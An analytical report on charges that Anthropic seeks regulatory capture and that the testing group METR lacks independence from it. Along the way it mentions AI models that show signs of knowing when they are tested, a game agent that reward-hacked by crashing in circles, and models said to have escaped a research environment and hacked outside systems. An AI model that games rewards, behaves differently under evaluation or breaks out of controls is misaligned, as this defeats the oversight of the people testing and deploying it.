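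In a post of 29 October 2023 that DailyAI reproduced, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture regulation of the AI industry. He told the scientists who warned of catastrophe, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, that they were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open AI research. He feared that a few companies in California and China would control what everyone reads and watches.

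Some of OpenAI's own statements had given these critics evidence. In an article on similar warnings from the investor Bill Gurley, Fortune (2023) quoted Altman telling lawmakers that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, then adding, "We still need them to comply with things." It also quoted OpenAI's admission that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for no longer publishing its models. The admission shows that a company can give safety as a reason for a decision it made mostly for commercial ones. But it concerned OpenAI's own models and had no bearing on Anthropic's lobbying.

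### What Sacks said, and when

Sacks was an early executive at PayPal, founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, and co-hosts the popular podcast All-In. In the spring of 2025, when he was the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Anthropic lobbied against the ban. Semafor reported that the lobbying had angered people around President Trump, as had Anthropic's hiring of Elizabeth Kelly, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had all worked on AI under President Biden.

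All-In discussed the subject at the end of May. An unsigned summary of the episode, *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside* (2025), describes effective altruism as the ideology and the source of money behind many AI safety organisations. It names Moskovitz as a major funder and cites Kelly and Chhabra as an overlap between supporters of regulation and Anthropic. It also records the hosts' suspicion that Amodei had timed a prediction of very high unemployment to help Anthropic raise money. The episode therefore included nearly every part of the later accusation. The summary does not separate Sacks's words from those of his co-hosts, and it is only a rough guide, since it wrongly attributes to Amodei a call to halt AI development.

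On 13 October 2025, Jack Clark published *Import AI 431* (2025), an issue of his newsletter containing a speech called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and his post made the charge famous. Bloomberg's report of the post, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), also quotes him calling the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Neither quotation mentions effective altruism, donors or former officials. Lee wrote in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) that the frustration behind the post had been building for months.

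Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, brought effective altruism into the dispute that week. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Krishnan shared one of Sacks's posts and added that the effective altruist and AI safety lobby was a traditional ally of the left, angry at its loss of influence. He wrote that an "AI safety industrial complex" wanted to use its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

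Sacks's own follow-ups focused on Anthropic and state laws. He argued that separate state laws would leave the United States with a "patchwork" of rules while it raced China. He also accused Anthropic of promoting "woke AI", meaning models with a left-wing slant, and 404 Media covered the accusation and Amodei's answer. When Bloomberg reported that his criticism had contributed to federal scrutiny of Anthropic, he replied that "nothing could be further from the truth". He said that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use and that Anthropic had chosen to present itself as an enemy of the administration.

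*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a November post by Sacks about why Americans distrust AI. Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by effective altruists such as Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, had spent $1 billion on turning the public against the technology. The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules or a pause. She traced much of their money to a few donors and called the result a "top down" movement. As proof that the spending had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 per cent of Americans.

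The poll is weak evidence for that, because the two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists have spent there. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. If the donors had shaped public opinion, the public would probably share their fears. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on the risks of AI because it wants the benefits too.

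Sacks left the White House in March 2026 and repeated his accusation that August. By then the policy debate had changed. Quartz (2026) reported that in July Amodei had proposed mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable models from start-ups and universities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google were also asking for rules, and warned that start-ups and open-source developers would find a complex certification process much harder than companies that already had lawyers and security teams.

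*David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the next exchange. The investor Gavin Baker said on All-In that people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated the accusation of regulatory capture. He then wrote on X that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He argued that models would wait in line for testing and approval, and that China would accept no such constraint. In September he attacked the testing group METR.

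The table sets out whom he named on each occasion, going by the summary of the podcast and the press reports of the rest.

| Occasion | Main target | Effective altruism or its donors | Former Biden officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-In, May 2025 | Anthropic and the safety groups | Yes, though the speaker is unclear | Yes, though the speaker is unclear |
| Post of 14 October 2025 | Anthropic | No | No |
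| Post of November 2025 | The donors | Yes | No |
| All-In and X, August 2026 | Anthropic | No | No |

People who cite Sacks for the claim that effective altruists captured AI policy on Anthropic's behalf usually combine the October and November posts, which Krishnan's remark made easy to do. Moskovitz's or Tallinn's investment in Anthropic would connect the two posts, but none of the statements the press quoted in August, October or November mentions it.

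### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument of the October post runs:

1. Anthropic describes AI as more frightening than the evidence supports.
2. The fear leads legislators, above all in the states, to pass rules that they would not otherwise pass.
3. Those rules burden start-ups and open-source developers more than they burden Anthropic.
4. Anthropic spreads the fear in order to get this result.
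5. Anthropic is therefore trying to capture the regulation of AI.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of attempting capture. Carpenter and Moss's standard also requires evidence that policy moved away from the public interest, which Sacks assumes when he calls the state laws a damaging frenzy. But he alleges intent outright, which the Politico article never did. If the fourth step were proven, it would establish intent, usually the hardest part of their standard to meet.

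Clark's speech is the best place to test the claim about fear. He compares humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light, and finds that the shapes really are creatures. He says he is "deeply afraid" because AI systems have begun to show signs of knowing that they are being tested or used as tools, and because they already write some of the code for their successors. He also recalls a 2016 boat-racing game in which an OpenAI program never finished the course because it could score more by crashing in circles and setting itself on fire. These examples are real, though a reader may find the creature metaphor overdone. Clark also calls himself "a true technology optimist" and expects AI to go further than almost anyone thinks.

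The policies in the speech are mild. Clark wanted the public to force AI companies to share economic data, monitor how their products affect mental health and child safety, and publish what they know about models that misbehave. He did not ask for licensing or limits on who may build AI. One passage does support Sacks's charge. Clark said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that there would surely be one. He may have been waiting for a chance to lobby, or he may have been worried and wanted to be prepared. He went on to say that the right preparation was a system of transparency.

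Events after October 2025 also bear on whether fear of AI is exaggerated. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. The incident makes it harder to dismiss warnings about loss of control as a sales technique, though it doesn't make extinction likely and the models weren't Anthropic's.

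"Principally responsible" is the weakest phrase in the post. Anthropic did back California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans, and no other major AI company publicly supported the law before it passed. But the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws. Anthropic is unlikely to have been the main reason for that vote, since most of those senators had barely begun to regulate its products.

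One new piece of support for the claim about intent appeared in August 2026, but it is hearsay. Baker did not say who had told him about Amodei's remark, and Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called it "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Even if the quotation is accurate, it shows only that Amodei expected his company to dominate, which he could expect without lobbying for it.

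Sacks also weakened his own charge that month by writing that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks's side thinks it "too powerful to centralize". This describes a sincere disagreement about where power should lie, and if Amodei holds his view honestly, he lacks the intent that capture requires. The complaint about queues is a separate argument. An office that tests the most capable models would delay Anthropic's own releases, so the complaint supports the charge of capture only if rivals would wait longer or give up.

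### Anthropic's answers

Clark replied first. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him calling the attack "perplexing", because Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and disagreed slightly on a few. He said the company had backed SB 53 only because Congress moved slowly, and compared the law to labels on food, medicine and aircraft. He also argued that simple rules now could prevent a harsh reaction later, like the one he believed had held back nuclear power.

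A week after Sacks's post, Amodei published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). In it, he answered "inaccurate claims" he had heard, without naming Sacks or effective altruism. Some of his answers are much stronger than others.

He wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups buy from Anthropic and that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". This is true of start-ups that build products on Claude, but it gives little reason to think Anthropic would avoid harming the much smaller number that train competing models, or open-source projects that give away what Anthropic sells. Stigler's theory concerns rivals like these, and a company can want few of them while wanting plenty of customers.

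Amodei said that Anthropic had always preferred one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws and had proposed one months earlier. It had opposed the ten-year ban on state laws because the ban offered no federal rule to replace them. That answers the accusation that Anthropic wants many conflicting laws, but not the accusation of capture, since a single national rule can protect established firms better than fifty state ones, as the Civil Aeronautics Board's regulation did for the airlines.

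The California exemption is Amodei's best point. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supported this to protect start-ups and had proposed an early version of it. A company that wanted to load costs on small competitors would be unlikely to ask for that. The exemption counters the third step of Sacks's argument, and the October post contains no rebuttal.

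Amodei said that Anthropic employed both Republicans and Democrats and that its advisory council included senior officials from the first Trump administration. Hiring from both parties, as other AI companies also do, is a fair defence against the charge of partisanship but a poor one against Kwak's worry about relationships, because friends in both parties give a firm more access than friends in one. Amodei also listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement, and wrote that the company had given up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

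He answered the charge of political bias by citing outside studies. In January 2025, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found Anthropic's main model less biased than most competitors' models, and users in a Stanford study had rated many rival models as more slanted than Anthropic's. He conceded that no model is balanced in every reply.

Amodei's August 2026 answer to Baker and Sacks was less defensive. According to Kahn, he wrote that people in Silicon Valley tend to see every regulation as capture, that people elsewhere tend to see regulation as a check on corporate power, and that both views are too simple. He said Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" and help smaller ones. He accepted that AI concentrates economic power, but blamed the cost of the computing needed to train and run the models. Kahn agreed with him on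 the main point, noting that a sandwich shop in San Francisco faces more federal regulation than an AI developer, yet the city has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn conceded that big chains probably cope with the rules more easily, so his comparison supports Peltzman's mixed picture.

In October 2025 Reid Hoffman, whose money had helped to start TechCongress, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. He disclosed that Greylock, the venture capital firm where he is a partner, had invested in Anthropic. Sacks called him "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Elon Musk, whose company xAI was missing from Hoffman's list, endorsed Sacks in one word. Hoffman complained that Sacks had not read the post, and nobody in the exchange discussed what SB 53 required.

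### The accusers' own interests

Hoffman's stake was much smaller than the interests on the other side. Fortune (2025) reported that while Sacks was setting government policy on AI, five New York Times reporters examined hundreds of his investments, most of them made through Craft Ventures. Sacks denied any conflict of interest. In October he complained that state laws were damaging start-ups, which Craft Ventures invests in.

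Other opponents of regulation have spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), has collected over $140 million from AI investors and executives to support candidates who favour light rules. One of its main backers is Andreessen Horowitz, whose founder accused others of buying influence over AI policy.

While defending a lawsuit from Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, and demanded to know who funded them. It said it wanted to find out whether Musk was behind its critics. The case against Coefficient Giving's grantees involves a different billionaire but similar reasoning, that a group's criticism of a company may be insincere because someone with an interest may be paying for it.

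*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, questioned the sincerity of capture accusations that serve the accuser, and cited Andreessen and LeCun among its examples. In its 17 interviews with AI policy experts, most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, though most did not think that American AI policy had been captured yet. A supporter of Sacks could reply that the lead author held a fellowship at RAND, which takes money from Coefficient Giving, and that the sample was small and left out anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Still, the investors' account treats capture as something that only supporters of regulation do, and so leaves out the kind these experts feared.

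None of this shows that Sacks is wrong. An investor in start-ups has a reason to exaggerate what a law will cost them, but he also has a reason to read it closely, and he may notice a burden that a disinterested professor would miss. Andreessen wrote in his own essay that it is not enough to identify the actors and "impugn their motives", although he then did so repeatedly. Adelstein, on the other side, said that rich people's belief in a risk is no argument against it. Clark's speech also fell short of this standard, since he suggested that some of those who call AI a mere tool were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to make people believe it.

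An accuser's interest matters most when his audience has to take his word for something. Baker's story about Amodei depends on unnamed sources and on Baker's own account of them, so it is reasonable to ask what he gains by telling it. Anyone can check Sacks's claim that SB 53 hurts small companies against the text of the law, without having to trust him.

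## The 2026 charge: that METR is not independent of Anthropic

In September 2026 the critics turned from the rules Anthropic supported to the outside evaluators who would check whether it kept its promises. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he asked the leading AI companies to slow down together. To verify such an agreement, he proposed that each company give a team of embedded evaluators from outside the company the kind of access an employee has. The team would check that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei gave METR as an example and compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the plan immediately, whatever other companies did.

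METR was already about to do something similar on a smaller scale. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) reported an eight-week agreement for METR to investigate four incidents in which Anthropic's models had hacked into outside systems.

### Kevin Bass's loop

Two days after the essay, Kevin Bass, a Substack author who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances. He claimed that the company had built "a regulatory capture machine that cannot be turned off".

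The machine Bass describes starts with Moskovitz, who put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, the foundation that Bass says funds most of the AI safety world. When Anthropic grows, the shares rise and the foundation has more to give. Some of the money goes to METR and some to the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. In his account, that journalism frightens the public into wanting more testing, so METR grows too, and the fear and the prospect of favourable rules make Anthropic more valuable. Bass argues that nobody in the loop can afford to stop, because a METR report that ruined Anthropic would also ruin the organisations that pay METR. "The evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll," he wrote, and he called on Congress to investigate.

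The post had nearly 5 million views when Protos published *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Protos reported that several readers had compared the arrangement to Sam Bankman-Fried's, and said it had not checked whether Bass was right.

When Politico made its version of the accusation in 2023, Open Philanthropy could reply that its grant-makers had no financial interest in Anthropic. That reply is weaker against Bass's version. If a charity owns Anthropic shares, the charity itself has a financial interest, even though no individual gets rich, and so does anyone who hopes for its grants.

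For the loop to return to Anthropic, Bass has to show that alarming journalism and strict testing raise the company's value. He says only that safety groups "drive hype for the models" and hold out the possibility of capture. Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist who largely agrees with him, cited a CNBC report that Anthropic planned to list public backlash against AI as a risk in its share offering documents. Companies list many possible risks in such documents, so this isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that Anthropic expects fear of AI to hurt its business.

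It is also unclear what evidence would persuade Bass that he was wrong. A mild METR report on Anthropic would look like a favour to the funders' investment, and an alarming one would feed the fear that he says Anthropic sells. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier, as ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported. The finding embarrassed Anthropic's chief executive, who had just called for a slowdown, but someone who already believed in the loop could take it as an advertisement.

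### The New York Post and David Sacks

According to Blaze Media's summary, the New York Post reported that METR had split off from the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, was once Dario Amodei's housemate and his colleague at OpenAI. The Post also reported that Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, had close ties to effective altruism at university, and that METR's chief scientist and several of its staff came from Oxford, which it treated as a centre of the movement. Blaze Media added that Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky and concluded that METR was "not as independent as advertised".

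David Sacks joined the criticism on 18 September. "Stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff," he wrote, as quoted by Erickson in Townhall. He also told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to give way so that they could "form a cartel", and said that insisting on their own regulatory framework would be another attempt at regulatory capture. Infobae, an Argentine news site, had reported a similar criticism from him on 15 September.

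Sacks had a reason to raise the two subjects together. Competitors who agree on how fast each will develop its product may be breaking antitrust law, and Amodei had written that it would help if the US government mediated talks about such an agreement, or at least made them possible. A pact to slow down looks better if an independent body verifies it. If the verifier belongs to one of the parties, the pact is much easier to see as a private arrangement between the two leading firms.

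Sacks also claimed less than Bass did. "Intertwined" describes a set of relationships, while Bass's post says what those relationships make people do.

### Which claims hold up

The accusers cited money, personal ties and shared beliefs as evidence. They often moved from one to another within a paragraph, which made the case look more uniform than it is.

| Claim | Made by | Kind of evidence | Status |
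|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz's foundation owns Anthropic shares | Bass | Money | Documented: Moskovitz says so himself |
| The stake is worth more than $7.7 billion | Bass | Money | Inferred: it matches the top of a Forbes range, 0.8 per cent, times Anthropic's valuation in May 2026 |
| The shares are most of Good Ventures' portfolio | Bass | Money | Not shown: the foundation's latest available tax filing gives $10.1 billion in assets and does not list Anthropic by name |
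| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | Bass | Money | Wrong |
| METR's funders would go under if Anthropic did | Bass | Money | Inferred, and doubtful for several of them |
| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first funding round | Townhall | Money | Wrong: Jaan Tallinn led it |
| METR began inside Christiano's centre | New York Post | Personal tie | Documented |
| Christiano and Amodei shared a house | New York Post | Personal tie | Documented |
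| METR is intertwined with Anthropic's staff | Sacks | Personal tie | Documented in part: METR discloses ties to AI companies in general |
| METR's people share effective altruist ideas | New York Post | Shared belief | Plausible for some, but a degree from Oxford does not show it |
| Anthropic uses METR to capture regulation | Bass and Sacks | All three | Inferred: none of the accusers produced an instruction or an agreement |

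On the last row, Infobae wrote that there was no proof that METR follows Anthropic's instructions, or that any coordinated strategy of capture exists.

Bass's payroll claim is false as he wrote it. METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and its rules also forbid donations made or directed by employees of frontier companies. Bass did not claim to have found a payment from Anthropic. He treated the money of a foundation that owns Anthropic shares as Anthropic's own, which is like saying that a university works for Apple because its endowment holds Apple stock. That comparison slightly understates METR's connection to Anthropic, since few endowments depend so heavily on one company.

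AI companies do give METR free use of their models. They normally charge for this by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. Two days after Bass's post, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that an organisation which turns down cash but takes tokens worth millions of dollars is not financially independent, though he was sure that METR would never resell them. METR says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also supplied access and tokens, so the free use is a reason to doubt METR's independence from the industry but not much reason to think it would favour Anthropic.

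The financial link between Moskovitz and METR is less direct than Bass suggested. METR does not name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving among its supporters, though it says the list is incomplete. Gyges found that METR had received a $10 million grant from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspected a tacit understanding that METR would get the money but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

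Bass overlooked a more direct link between METR and Anthropic. METR lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs Tallinn's giving, and Tallinn was one of Anthropic's earliest investors. This link supports Sacks's claim that METR was intertwined with Anthropic's investors better than Bass's argument did.

### Christiano, Barnes and the shared office

Christiano and Amodei lived in the same group house as Karnofsky while both were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Christiano's centre later hired Barnes, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, to lead the team that left in 2023 to become METR.

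Christiano was still on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust at the time, so for some months the founder of METR's parent organisation helped to choose Anthropic's directors. An auditor in his position would have had to declare this, and probably to stand aside. But the trustees had no financial stake in the company, and Christiano had left the Trust more than two years before Amodei wrote his essay. The shared house dates from even earlier and is little evidence about METR's present staff, though it does explain why Amodei would have thought of METR first.

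Critics sometimes attributed these ties to the wrong people. Gyges compared METR to an auditor who had lived in the client's house and had an executive married to the client's sister. The housemate was Christiano and the husband is Karnofsky. METR's staff thanked Karnofsky in some of its early work, but none of these accounts identifies him as a METR executive. Gyges made a stronger point when he noted that several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent jobs at Coefficient Giving.

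Barnes, by contrast, used to work for two of Anthropic's competitors. Infobae reports that METR's staff includes people who used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A competent testing group would probably need such people, since hardly anyone learns to work with the most advanced models anywhere else. Bank supervision and aviation inspection have the same problem, and the usual remedy is to bar new staff from overseeing their former employers for a period.

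The most useful evidence on personal ties came from METR. In a report that Gyges quotes, it disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. These ties are close to Kwak's cultural capture and, unlike the group house, they are current. The disclosure doesn't single out Anthropic. It also omits how many staff have such ties and whether someone with a close friend at a company may work on that company's assessment, and a reader would need to know both to judge how much the ties matter.

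### Shared beliefs

The New York Post cited universities and student friendships as evidence that METR and Anthropic share beliefs. METR's mission statement would have been better evidence. In it, METR warns that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and Amodei says nearly the same. Many people at Anthropic have also moved in effective altruist circles. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that nearly 30 of them registered for an effective altruist conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined. Amodei and Jack Clark have signed a public pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities, although the Amodeis have since distanced themselves from the movement.

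The effect of a shared belief is less obvious than the critics assumed. A tester who thinks AI could kill everyone has a strong reason to look hard for danger in every model, including Claude, but may also be more trusting of a company whose leaders talk the same way. The second tendency is the concern, and a rule against taking the company's money does not prevent it.

### The replies

Moskovitz answered, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." Protos quotes only that sentence. It is consistent with the promise he made in 2023 and rebuts any suggestion that he funds testers to enrich himself, but Bass had not accused him of that. The loop Bass described depends on a foundation owning the shares, which Moskovitz's reply confirmed.

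Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. That is correct, but when Good Ventures gets richer, Berger's staff have more money to direct. One commenter replied that the distinction missed the point and brought up Karnofsky's marriage. The commenter also said there would be an obvious conflict if any of Coefficient Giving's board members were large METR donors, but did not say that any were.

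A few days before Bass's post, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* quoted Berger as saying of AI companies that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves." Sacks seems to agree, though he would say that testing by a group funded even indirectly by Coefficient Giving is a form of self-regulation.

METR's defence is mostly in its written policies. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in each assessment. According to Protos, the policy says METR has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company, and "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". METR says independent funding helps keep its research accurate, and it lists many supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. Several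 of these have no evident reason to care about Anthropic's share price, and METR would presumably survive in some reduced form if the company failed.

Barnes had been franker in an earlier fundraising post in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, where she said that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Her examples included free access to models and METR's willingness at the time to accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR now refuses such donations.

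Without the new rule, Anthropic staff could have become METR's largest donors within a year or two. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, which Transformer put at about $5.4 billion each on the company's February valuation. The rule bans gifts that employees make or direct, but it might not cover a gift to a fund whose managers then choose METR on their own. Semafor expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the two main channels for the new money.

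### What METR could do inside Anthropic

Gyges thought "regulatory capture" was the wrong name for this, because METR regulates nobody and so cannot be captured. He objected to the comparison with banking because a bank supervisor works for the government and can help send bankers to prison, whereas METR has access to Anthropic only by invitation, which Anthropic can withdraw. He would have preferred a contract that gave a professional auditor powers it could enforce. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, against thousands at Anthropic, and Gyges suspected that only a handful of METR's worked on evaluations. METR's website listed 25 technical staff in late November, which is still too few to supervise a company of that size.

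These objections would hold even if METR's staff had no ties to Anthropic. They also bear on the charge of capture, because an evaluator who can't compel anything is of limited use to a company that wants to keep rivals out, which would take a law. Amodei does want Congress to require third-party auditing, and Erickson predicts that METR will be the auditor. Capture is mostly a forecast for now, but it would become a real question if Congress passed such a law and wrote METR into it.

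METR does have some ties to government, however. It has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI systems, and it belongs to a consortium set up by the US standards agency and to a California task force on cybersecurity. Neither Bass nor Sacks mentioned these ties in the statements that circulated. The ties would have supported their case better than the word "payroll" did, because the European office applies the EU's rules to AI companies, and a group that advises regulators can influence rules without having authority of its own.

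Gyges also accused METR of complicity for not correcting Amodei's comparison. METR had issued a similar correction before. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces a statement that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight, and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. METR said then that its main aim was to develop methods that a government, a company or another outside group could use. That statement predates the new arrangement. Once METR's staff have company laptops and a duty to report incidents, their work is much closer to supervision.

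### The Tarbell Center and Jacob Coxon

Bass wrote that the Tarbell Center places "AI Doom" articles in The Verge, Science, the Los Angeles Times, The Dispatch, TIME and other outlets. He described its funding accurately. Protos found that Coefficient Giving had made two direct grants to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025. Tarbell says it does not let donors control its reporting.

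A think tank makes the same promise, but journalism gives outsiders more to check because the articles are public and the editors of Science and TIME decide what they print. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, which disclosed in an article mapping Anthropic's ties to effective altruism that Coefficient Giving was its main funder. A publicity arm for the network would probably not have commissioned that article. Donors can still influence which subjects get covered by paying for reporters who cover AI rather than another industry, and Tarbell's promise about control doesn't rule that out.

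Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly on 8 September, saying that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Bass presented him as a product of the loop. Erickson's column in Townhall gives the details:

- Coxon had worked at Anthropic for no more than four months, and in 2022 he had taken a scholarship from Good Ventures.
- The Wall Street Journal published its exclusive 18 minutes before he posted.
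- The first three accounts to spread the post belonged to people who run groups with money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
- Of 3,500 accounts that reposted him, in a sample by Parker Thayer, 76 per cent were foreign.

Erickson said at the end of the column that Claude had written nearly all of it, and it contains the error about Moskovitz and the first funding round, so these details need independent confirmation. If they are all correct, the timing would show that Coxon planned his announcement with a newspaper, as people who resign in protest often do. The scholarship would show that he had been close to the movement for years. The accounts would show that groups with Tallinn's money wanted the warning to spread, as they would have whoever had resigned. The figure for foreign accounts means little unless we know what share of X's users are foreign. None of the details involves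 Anthropic asking for anything, and it seems unlikely that a company would arrange for its own researcher to accuse its industry of endangering everyone a few weeks before its shares went on sale.

### Calls for an investigation

In the first week, Protos, Infobae and Blaze Media mentioned no congressional committee or federal agency that had taken up Bass's call. After Sacks's post, Erickson was still writing that somebody in a hearing room "ought to ask who hired the man wearing the badge". The only step in Congress that his column reports is a bill to create a cabinet-level agency to police AI, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced within days of Coxon's resignation. Erickson expects the agency's expert advisers to come from nonprofits with the same donors.

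## Two other explanations of the same ties

Most of the ties that Bass and Sacks cite are real, but others draw quite different conclusions from them. Defenders of the donor network think that a few people who feared AI early went on to found the company, make the grants and run the tests. Critics who want much tighter control of AI companies think Anthropic has hardly any overseers worth capturing.

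### A common cause

Defenders say the ties grew out of a shared belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In their account, this belief led some people to start an AI company that promised to be careful, others to fund research on the danger, and others to build tests for it. These people knew one another because for years few others took the subject seriously, so the ties could have formed without anyone buying influence.

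The best evidence for this explanation is that some of these ties are older than Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, traces his own work on AI's risks to 2016, "long before Anthropic was founded". The paper he links to, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, had six authors, including Paul Christiano, whose research centre later gave rise to METR, and Chris Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's grants to OpenAI and CSET also came before Anthropic existed.

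The 2017 grant to OpenAI is also some evidence that the donors did not set out to enrich Anthropic's founders, since it funded what became the founders' chief competitor. A critic can reply that Amodei and Christiano, Karnofsky's housemates, both worked at OpenAI at the time, so friendship was already influencing the donors' grants before Anthropic existed. The dates don't rule that out.

The other half of the case is that few people have the right skills. As an invented example, suppose that 500 people work on AI risk and each has ten close friends among the others. If a testing group hires 35 of them at random and a company's safety team hires another 50, there will be about 35 friendships between the two groups on average (35 × 50 × 10/499), without anyone arranging them. The existence of ties alone is therefore weak evidence of capture. A competent testing group with no friends at Anthropic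 would be more surprising than one with some. If this is right, METR should have similar ties to the safety staff of other companies, and its disclosure does refer to AI companies in general. Someone who doubts METR's independence may still struggle to name a group better placed to do the work.

Chance doesn't explain all of these ties, because Anthropic chose Christiano and Jason Matheny as trustees and hired Karnofsky. Its defenders would say that few potential trustees both understood AI risk and had no stake in the company, which is plausible.

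The explanation accounts better for how the ties began than for what they do now, because people who join a cause for one reason can have several more reasons to defend it ten years later. Good Ventures now owns Anthropic shares, and Karnofsky, who used to help give its money away, works for the company.

### Sincere belief and private gain

Critics have two answers to the common-cause account. One is that a person can sincerely support regulation and still gain from it. The libertarian magazine Reason made this argument in 2025, when Amodei wrote in the New York Times against the ten-year ban on state AI laws. It said that scepticism is warranted whenever the head of an established firm asks for more regulation, and that Anthropic would face less competition if he got his way. The argument doesn't depend on what Amodei believes. But it applies equally to good and bad rules, so it is a reason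 to read a proposal closely but doesn't show whether the proposal is good.

Zarkesh (2026), a former employee, gives a more searching version of this explanation in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh reports joining Anthropic in October 2024, coming to lead an internal research infrastructure team, and leaving partly because of doubts that the company's existence made the world better off. Zarkesh does not accuse anyone of bad faith, and thinks that the founders meant what they said and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. The letter traces the trouble to the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep the company ahead, which makes each compromise that does so easier to justify. Zarkesh was disturbed by how much it took for the company to make a decision that risked falling behind.

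The letter traces this through Anthropic's changes of strategy. At first the company was unsure whether to do research that makes models more capable. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and later came to think that pushing the frontier forward was desirable. Each step was defensible on its own and also suited the business.

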